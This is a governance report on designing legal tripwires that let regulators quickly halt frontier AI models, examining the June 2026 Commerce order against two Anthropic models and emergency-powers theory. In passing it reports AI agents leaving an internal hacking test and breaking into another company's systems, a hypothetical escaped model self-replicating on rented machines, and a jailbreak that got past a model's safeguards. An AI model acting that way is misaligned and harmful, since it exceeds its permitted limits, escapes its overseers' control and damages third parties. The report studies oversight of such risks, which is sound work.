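# Designing legitimate tripwires for sudden intervention in frontier AI development

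## What an AI tripwire is and why speed strains legitimacy

In AI governance, a tripwire is a condition that lawmakers or regulators set in advance, together with the response it permits or requires. Once the condition is met, a public authority may quickly halt or restrict an AI system, without the months of notice, evidence and argument that normally come before a government order against a company. Tripwires mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time they are built. Other fields have long used similar devices. Stock exchanges, for example, stop trading when prices fall by a preset amount. In AI, tripwires barely exist as law. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system.

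Suppose a cloud company calls an AI regulator at nine on a Friday night to report that a customer account is running what looks like a copy of an unreleased frontier model. The developer has no record of putting it there, and the account is renting more machines every hour. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario much like this one to test governments. Who would notice? Which agency would be responsible, whom should it consult, and what legal powers would it need?

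Something similar happened in July 2026. OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills with the safeguards turned down. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions on computers, got out onto the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

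Before Monday, the regulator can call the developer and ask for help. It can also ask a court for an injunction, but American courts require it to show that irreparable harm is likely, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a mere possibility is not enough. On Friday night, the regulator may only be able to show a possibility. Or it can use a power that Congress wrote for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. With a tripwire in place, the regulator could check whether the condition holds and sign the order. On Perez's reading, no American law written for AI confers that power.

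### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has five parts, and a draft that omits one leaves it to whoever is on duty. The trigger is the event or measurement that sets it off: here, perhaps, a copy of a frontier model running on machines that its developer does not control. The decision-maker is the named official who may act on it, with a deputy for weekends. The permitted action might be an order to the cloud company to freeze the account and preserve its contents for 72 hours, and nothing wider. The explanation is a written account of the evidence, the legal basis and the aim, due within a day or so. Review means that a court or another independent body looks at the order soon afterwards and can end it. (The hours and days are only for illustration.)

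Much of the AI safety literature uses "tripwire" more narrowly. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies it only to the trigger, a capability that would require the developer to adopt costly safeguards or delay if a model turned out to have it. This is the "if" half of what Karnofsky and others call an if-then commitment. In this report, the tripwire also includes the "then", as well as the people who carry it out and the people who check them.

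An emergency power without a preset trigger differs from a tripwire because it leaves the timing to the agency that holds it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the authority to ground the model immediately, but it could choose when to do so. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA acted on March 13, the last of the main aviation regulators to do so. A preset trigger would have removed some of the FAA's discretion over timing.

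Under licensing, a developer must wait for the regulator's approval, whereas a tripwire lets it proceed unless the regulator intervenes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for licensing, and describes approval regulation as an attempt to prevent an emergency far in advance. Licensing therefore requires officials to judge every model, while a tripwire requires them to judge very few, but to do so overnight.

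In ordinary enforcement, an agency investigates, proves that a company broke a rule, hears its defence and imposes a penalty. The developer in the Friday case may have broken no rule. The order is based on danger and includes no finding of fault, so it would be wrong to use such an order as a punishment.

A company's own safety policy comes closest to a tripwire. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as already containing triggers, named decision bodies and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the company that would lose money from a halt also decides whether the trigger has fired. The paper adds that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. *The Path for Federal Frontier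 AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, accuses developers of backsliding on their commitments over the past year. Even an honest policy would not help much in a Friday-night emergency, because a developer cannot give orders to a cloud company it does not own.

### Where an order can take effect

A frontier model passes through four stages, and an order means something different at each.

During training, the developer runs enormous computations to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. An order at this stage pauses the run. No customer loses anything, but nobody yet knows much about what the finished model will be able to do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable capability levels, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, at which development would have to halt. That works only if someone tests the model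 before it is finished.

The next stage is internal use, when staff put the model to work inside the company, often on AI research itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that outsiders have limited oversight of this stage, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found its governance apparently absent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may keep a model for its own use for the whole of the model's life. The July agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, and one of the models involved had not yet been released. A power that began only at release would not have covered that model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue more generally that rules about deployment miss some of the most serious future risks for this reason.

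At release, the developer either hosts the model, so that users send requests to its servers, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. An order at this point delays the launch. The fourth stage is operation after release. If the model is hosted, the developer can still cut off access within hours, but by then hospitals, banks and software firms may depend on the service, and stopping it can do damage.

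Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on private hardware without contacting the developer, and attackers can strip out the safeguards. An order could still cover the download page and the large cloud companies, but not the copies on private drives, and nobody would know how many of those there were. A tripwire for such a model therefore has to trigger before publication, based on evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards. A stolen or escaped copy creates the same problem, which is why the regulator in the Friday case cannot comfortably wait until Monday.

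### Three senses of legitimacy

A regulator's order may not last, even once it is signed. Reversal happens when a court, a legislature, the executive or widespread non-compliance undoes an intervention or the power behind it. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked it, objecting that the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The court had undone the measure but not the department's power to act, and the department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. A planned ending does not count as reversal. For example, the FAA lifted its ban on the 737 MAX in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs that every aircraft needed before flying again.

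An order's main protection from reversal is its legitimacy, meaning its standing as lawful, justified and accepted by those it affects. These properties are separate. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon, 2005) distinguishes legal, moral and sociological legitimacy, and *Author's Response* (Fallon, 2020) defines each. Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria. An act has moral legitimacy if it deserves respect, even from people who think it mistaken. It has sociological legitimacy if people believe it deserves respect, whether or not it does.

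Fallon's example of a split is the Nazi regime, which may have had wide acceptance in Germany in the 1930s but had no moral legitimacy. The June 2026 order is a smaller example. It had a plausible legal basis, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) argues that it had no standard and that its facts were contested. Conversely, an official with no statutory power who persuaded a data centre to shut down an escaped model might be morally right and popular but still lose in court.

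Fallon also separates legitimacy from correctness, which matters a great deal for tripwires because some alarms will be false. An order can deserve respect even if the danger turns out to be absent, provided something other than its correctness supports it. If only correct orders were legitimate, every false alarm would discredit the power to issue them, and a sensible official would learn to wait for certainty. Fallon names three sources of moral legitimacy: democratic decision, substantive justice and fair procedure. In an emergency, the official is least sure of the substance, so an order's legitimacy has to depend more on democracy and procedure.

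### What speed costs

Acting quickly also weakens procedure, most obviously by limiting the evidence available. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before any finding of cause, but two of the planes had already crashed. An AI regulator may have only a test result that the developer disputes. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) notes that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so a quick retest that finds nothing would do little to settle the dispute. In the July incident, the regulator would not even have known that weekend who should receive the order. Thin evidence weakens the moral case for acting and gives a reviewing court little basis for upholding the order.

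An emergency order also, by definition, does not wait for a hearing. People usually defend hearings as fair to the accused, but with AI they also help the government get the facts right, because the developer knows more about its model than anyone in government does. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's complaint about the June order included the letter's lack of specific details about the security concern. A company can hardly correct a mistake without those details.

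Finally, speed concentrates discretion. One or two people may make a decision over a weekend that would normally pass through several offices. Those they restrain will wonder about favouritism, and even a baseless suspicion makes the decision harder to accept. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect such decisions to rest on thin evidence and political chance. If a developer found dangerous biological capabilities in its next model and had no duty to report them, they argue, its executives might hesitate to tell an administration that acts this way. An order that companies see as arbitrary can therefore make them less likely to warn the government about the next danger.

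### Why commit in advance

The argument for a tripwire is that a government can do much of the work of justifying a halt in advance. A legislature can openly debate which dangers warrant one. Developers can contest the threshold before anyone knows whose model will cross it, so nobody can plausibly claim the rule was written to target a particular developer. When a model appears to cross the threshold, the regulator's decision is then much closer to a question of fact, although the hearing about that particular model still has to come after the halt.

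A commitment may also be easier to agree on than a forecast. Bengio and colleagues want policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A sceptic who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by accepting a rule that binds only if they arrive, though someone must pay for testing and reporting in the meantime. Mengesha points to experiments with games modelled on climate negotiations, in which players stop paying to avert a catastrophe once they are unsure where its threshold lies. A legal threshold at least gives rival developers one line to plan around, even if the actual danger threshold lies elsewhere.

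One precedent for drafting early is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a class of refrigerant gases. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) notes that the American-led draft was ready years before it was politically possible to adopt it. From such cases, Chatham House argues for emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. However, Kigali is better evidence for preparing a text in advance than for activating it automatically, since governments still chose when to adopt it.

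The main worry is that a rule written early will fit the real emergency badly. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and plans built around influenza did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. The problem looks worse for AI. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that those drawing tripwires were making educated guesses and refining them as they went. He sketched six candidates, covering weapons advice, persuasion, cyber operations and automated AI research. None describes agents that leave a test environment without being told to and attack another company, although a model able to do so might well have met the one about finding software flaws. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to loosen the rule, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen.

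This doubt is serious, but it applies mainly to the trigger. A government can settle who signs, how soon the reasons are due and which court hears the challenge without foreseeing the emergency. In a pilot that tentatively supports this, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a deliberately varied set of AI crises. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When they counted only measures that could decide the outcome, institutional mobilisation was no longer near the top and containing a deployed model came first. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so a larger exercise might produce a different ranking. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss the broader idea that governments should build the institutional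 capacity to respond to AI even if they cannot predict what it will do.

To cover dangers missing from the list, a drafter can add a general clause that lets the regulator act on any threat of comparable gravity. The tripwire will then cover more emergencies, but the clause will also return to one official much of the discretion the list was meant to remove.

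## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the frontier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals. Anthropic shut them down worldwide overnight. The government had no tripwire in place, so officials had to work out the legal basis, the threshold and the remedy as they went.

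The government had just chosen a voluntary approach. On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on advanced AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones to cover.

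Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing. But the disclaimer left agencies' export control powers intact, because another clause preserved every power they already held by law.

### The shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The government learned of their report.

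What happened next is disputed. Rozenshtein relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that it reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and described it in a report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time,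 so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The shutdown seems to have taken longer. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

### A law written for something else

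Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce usually uses these letters to tell an American maker of chips or chip equipment that it needs a licence to supply particular customers in China. The order to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

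The letter rested on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that pose an unacceptable risk of serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, notes that the order also barred Canadians, although the regulation applies only to listed countries, and that Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind.

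It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power.

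Commerce could argue that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the replies. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak, since the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can take that apart too. Rozenshtein is more open to Commerce's position, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. Even on his theory, though, the case for banning all foreign access would depend on Anthropic's safeguards being inadequate.

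Relying on export law also distorted the remedy. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but export law distinguishes people by nationality. Read literally, the letter would have left Fable 5 open to every American, with the jailbreak still usable. It led to a full shutdown only because Anthropic could not distinguish its users by nationality.

### The evidence

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Sacks described a far greater danger, the "operability of a cyber weapon".

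Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the technique had led Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight produced the same demonstration. If so, an attacker denied Fable 5 could have used another model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so we cannot tell from them what a more skilled attacker could have done with the same technique.

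The government gave its fullest public defence of the order in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. Kessler said that assessing models was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published the evaluation Kessler described, so outsiders cannot reconcile the two accounts.

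### How the order ended

The two sides began meeting within days. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the worry was about who was using it.

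Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Reuters report carried by DW. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

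The only remedy the letter described was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the ban. A lawsuit was possible but difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

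### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the partial reprieve, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step". Axios reports that OpenAI described the government's reviews as unsustainable. The government did not use an export order, but two weeks after the Anthropic letter, a developer had good reason to doubt that such a request was optional.

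When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, and Kessler's reply is the strongest evidence for this view. Unlike in an ordinary licensing system, however, a developer breaks no published rule by releasing a model without asking, and developers who do ask are not told what they have to prove.

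The framework was finished by its August 1 deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it and to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Industry had commented on a draft, but at an early-August meeting officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the companies were essentially working from memory. The final text had no process for publicly reporting incidents like the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier. Semafor warned in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that companies not at the meeting might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

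The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at Commerce's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

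The government still has not published the framework's text, an official list of participants, the legal authority it claims for the framework, or the threshold at which the framework covers a model. There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason does not justify secrecy about who decides, how long a review may last, or how a company can object.

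### Measured against the five parts

The June order had no preset trigger. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the government and others to attack Fable 5's safeguards, but they had not agreed on a result that would block the release. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A regulator could base a trigger on such a scale but should be wary of letting developers set the cut-off.

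The clearest part of the order was who made the decision, since a cabinet secretary signed the letter. But there was no interagency review, and Kessler said none was required. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including who in the administration could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

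The permitted action was too broad and badly aimed. The ban on foreign employees may have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from working on them, as Rozenshtein warned at the time. The order had no written explanation, no automatic review and no expiry date, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

The House members also asked what criteria would end the restriction. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it ended on June 30 because Anthropic met a condition or because the government backed down. The FAA avoided that ambiguity with the 737 MAX by specifying the repairs before it let the plane fly again.

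### Was the government right to act?

The order may have been justified on the information Commerce had. A credible company had reported a way around the safeguards of a model that Anthropic describes as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Sacks is right, officials had already asked for a fix and been refused. Commerce used the fastest tool it had, got the technique blocked and lifted the order in 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the bluntness of the response on the lack of proportionate remedies and a trusted process for evaluating models.

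Part of the critics' case is a suspicion that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but Commerce had given no reasons that might have eased the suspicion. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

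Most of what was missing could have been added quickly. Lutnick could have included a paragraph of reasons and a two-week expiry date on Friday afternoon without delaying the shutdown. A narrower remedy would have been harder, because export law let him demand a licence but gave him no obvious way to order Anthropic to block one technique and leave the rest of the model running. Only Congress can grant that power, and several bills introduced since June try to do so.

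## What emergency-powers theory says about authorising fast action

A power to halt an AI model overnight is an emergency power, and political theorists have argued about such powers since the Roman Republic. Most of them had wars, revolts and terrorist attacks in mind, but the Commerce Department faced the same problem in June. An official has to act before anyone can check the evidence, and someone has to be able to stop the official afterwards.

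### The Roman dictatorship

Rome normally divided government among elected magistrates, each with full authority in his own field. *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022) describes the dictator as a special official for crises, usually military ones, who could direct the immediate response. The Senate would propose that the two consuls, the republic's chief executives, appoint one. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, identifies two basic limits. The consul who made the appointment could not appoint himself, and the dictator could serve no more than six months, with no renewal.

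During those months the dictator had vast military and police powers, although the Senate still controlled his money and he could not start an offensive war. A consul who named a dictator was handing power to another man, so he had a strong incentive to resist unless the danger was real. The Romans named about ninety dictators over three centuries and, by Ackerman's account, none stayed past his term.

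Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, treat the separation of roles as central to the Roman model, in which one body declares the emergency and another wields the power. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter had already made this separation a general rule in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), writing that those who will hold the power should decide neither when it begins nor when it ends. But he also believed that a democracy in crisis must be altered "to whatever degree is necessary", as quoted in a review in *Book Reviews and Notices*, so long as the purpose is to restore normal conditions.

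By that rule, the June order failed at both ends, since Lutnick both imposed it and decided when to lift it.

The Roman record is weaker evidence for written limits than it looks, because a time limit works only if other people are able and willing to enforce it. According to *Roman Dictatorship Emergency Government and the Limits of Legality*, informal restraints did more than legal ones to control the dictator. When those restraints decayed, the six-month rule did not hold. Sulla took Rome by force and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

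Rome also had no tripwire. The Senate judged each crisis as it came, and rules set in advance covered only who could hold the power and for how long.

### Can law govern an emergency at all?

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the usual views on emergency powers into two groups. Legalists want responses to a crisis to be entirely legal and emergency powers to be constrained, while extralegalists think a serious crisis demands action outside the law.

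Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, took the extralegal position to its extreme in 1922: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no rule can describe in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what it will take to end it. Someone must therefore decide that the normal law no longer applies, and on his view that person holds the real power in the state, whatever the constitution provides.

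Schmitt's premise applies to tripwires, since any list of triggers will have gaps. But his conclusion does not follow from it. The Romans could forbid a consul from appointing himself dictator without foreseeing a particular invasion. Weimar Germany, where Schmitt was writing, gives a reason to keep such limits. Its constitution contained broad emergency provisions, and Ackerman calls their role in the Nazis' rise catastrophic.

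Oren Gross, an American law professor, made a more democratic extralegal proposal in 2003. He accepts that officials will sometimes have to break the law to protect the public, and he wants them to admit it publicly. The public then decides whether to ratify what they did or hold them liable. Gross worries that if officials instead claim to be acting legally, courts will stretch the law to cover them and that precedent will outlast the crisis. Abraham Lincoln did something similar when he suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court, at the start of the Civil War. He told Congress he had trusted that it would ratify his actions, and in 1863 Congress passed a law authorising suspension.

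Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue in a panic may whip up more panic and never return to the law. AI adds a practical difficulty, because the order has to persuade a company to act within hours. If the official admits the order is illegal, the cloud company's lawyers will point out that the company is free to ignore it and might owe its customer damages for obeying. Still, Gross's worry about precedent fits the events of June rather well. Lutnick claimed statutory authority, and if a court had agreed that a foreigner's access to a hosted model is an export, later governments could have used the same reading against other online software.

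In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues that officials must be able to justify their actions in law throughout an emergency. He thinks legislatures, agencies and judges should all help make that possible. In his terms, officials in a "black hole" act under no legal control, while in a "grey hole" some controls exist on paper but are too weak to restrain anyone. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes are worse because they make unrestrained government look lawful.

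The June order was close to a grey hole. It rested on a statute and a regulation, but Anthropic had no written statement of reasons to contest and little prospect of review outside the Commerce Department.

Judges often defer to the government in a crisis, which is a difficulty for Dyzenhaus. In 1944, in *Korematsu v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Hugo Black, whom Ackerman calls a great civil libertarian, wrote the opinion. Correction took decades, and a company would not survive so long a wait. President Ford formally rescinded the underlying order in 1976, Congress compensated the detainees in 1988, and the Court did not disown the decision until 2018.

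The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule conclude from cases like this in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that law does little to restrain a modern president and that most of the restraint comes from politics. Presidents need votes and the cooperation of people who could refuse it. A president who wants the public to trust him therefore has reason to limit himself, for instance by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent panel check his claims.

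President Trump's border emergency of February 2019 is a good test of their theory. He declared it to get around Congress, which had repeatedly refused him the money he wanted (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Weitzman (2021) cites one poll in which 37 percent approved and 55 percent disapproved, and another in which six in ten disapproved. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump's veto held, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The emergency ended on January 20, 2021, the day his successor took office.

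So an election ended the emergency after the law had failed to, which supports Posner and Vermeule. But that took 23 months, and Trump reinstated the emergency on the day he returned to office in 2025. Elections are too slow to restrain an order that can do most of its damage in weeks. Posner and Vermeule's idea of self-restraint is more useful. If the government had strong evidence against Fable 5, it could easily have gained trust by showing that evidence to an independent panel.

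### Ackerman's escalating majorities

Ackerman accepts that courts are poor at managing panic and gives the main job to the legislature. Writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he argued that terrorists could kill huge numbers of people but could not replace the American government. He therefore thought the government needed powers to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, above all the power to detain suspects on less evidence than criminal law requires. He saw a greater danger that politicians would make those powers permanent.

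His solution is to make each extension harder to obtain than the last. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or up to two weeks if it is not. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, each renewal lasts two months. The first needs 60 percent of the vote, the second 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

Suppose an attack takes place on March 1 while Congress is in session, and the first vote grants two months. If all 435 members of the House of Representatives vote, the schedule looks like this:

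| Period | Approval needed | House votes to continue | House votes to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 to March 8 | President alone | None | None |
| March 8 to May 8 | Simple majority | 218 | 218 |
| May 8 to July 8 | 60 percent | 261 | 175 |
| July 8 to September 8 | 70 percent | 305 | 131 |
| From September 8, every two months | 80 percent | 348 | 88 |

By the autumn, about a fifth of the House can end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to change behaviour well before then. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use his powers mildly. Legislators who were afraid to vote no in March can point to two earlier yes votes when they refuse in July. The president also cannot avoid this threshold by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another the next morning, because the majority required for a new one falls only in two-month steps.

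Rising majority requirements also tempt the executive to hide its mistakes, since it can no longer rely on party loyalty to get the votes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the chair and most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. The committees could keep sensitive details secret but would have to report to the whole legislature before each vote.

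South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority of Parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes.

Ackerman doubts that a careful legal definition of an emergency restrains anyone by itself, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch it and a frightened public will listen to the president. In his view, a definition becomes useful when the executive must keep seeking approval from people who can refuse it, because they can do so on the grounds that the facts don't meet the definition. If he is right, even a tripwire with a precise capability threshold will not restrain an agency that alone decides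 whether a model has crossed it.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) oppose a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. Ackerman himself discusses a related fear, that officials who have an emergency procedure will start using it for moderate crises. The United States has had a rough test of this fear since 1976, when Congress passed the National Emergencies Act.

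### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973, a special Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in effect. The earliest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

When declaring an emergency, the president must send Congress a proclamation, publish it and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, according to Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). Other laws contain the emergency powers, and The Preamble notes that one of these powers concerns dumping garbage at sea.

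While drafting the Act, the House rejected an amendment defining a national emergency and another requiring Congress's approval for an emergency to last beyond 30 days. The president could therefore declare an emergency, use the powers and renew them, without the separation of roles that Rome had. Congress kept one strong check, the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority of both houses and does not go to the president for signature.

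The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983, when it held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president. In 1985, Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, whereas under Ackerman's scheme 21 senators could eventually end one.

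Congress has not used the other checks much either. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. Ackerman found in 2004 that neither house had ever done so, and courts had held there was no legal remedy.

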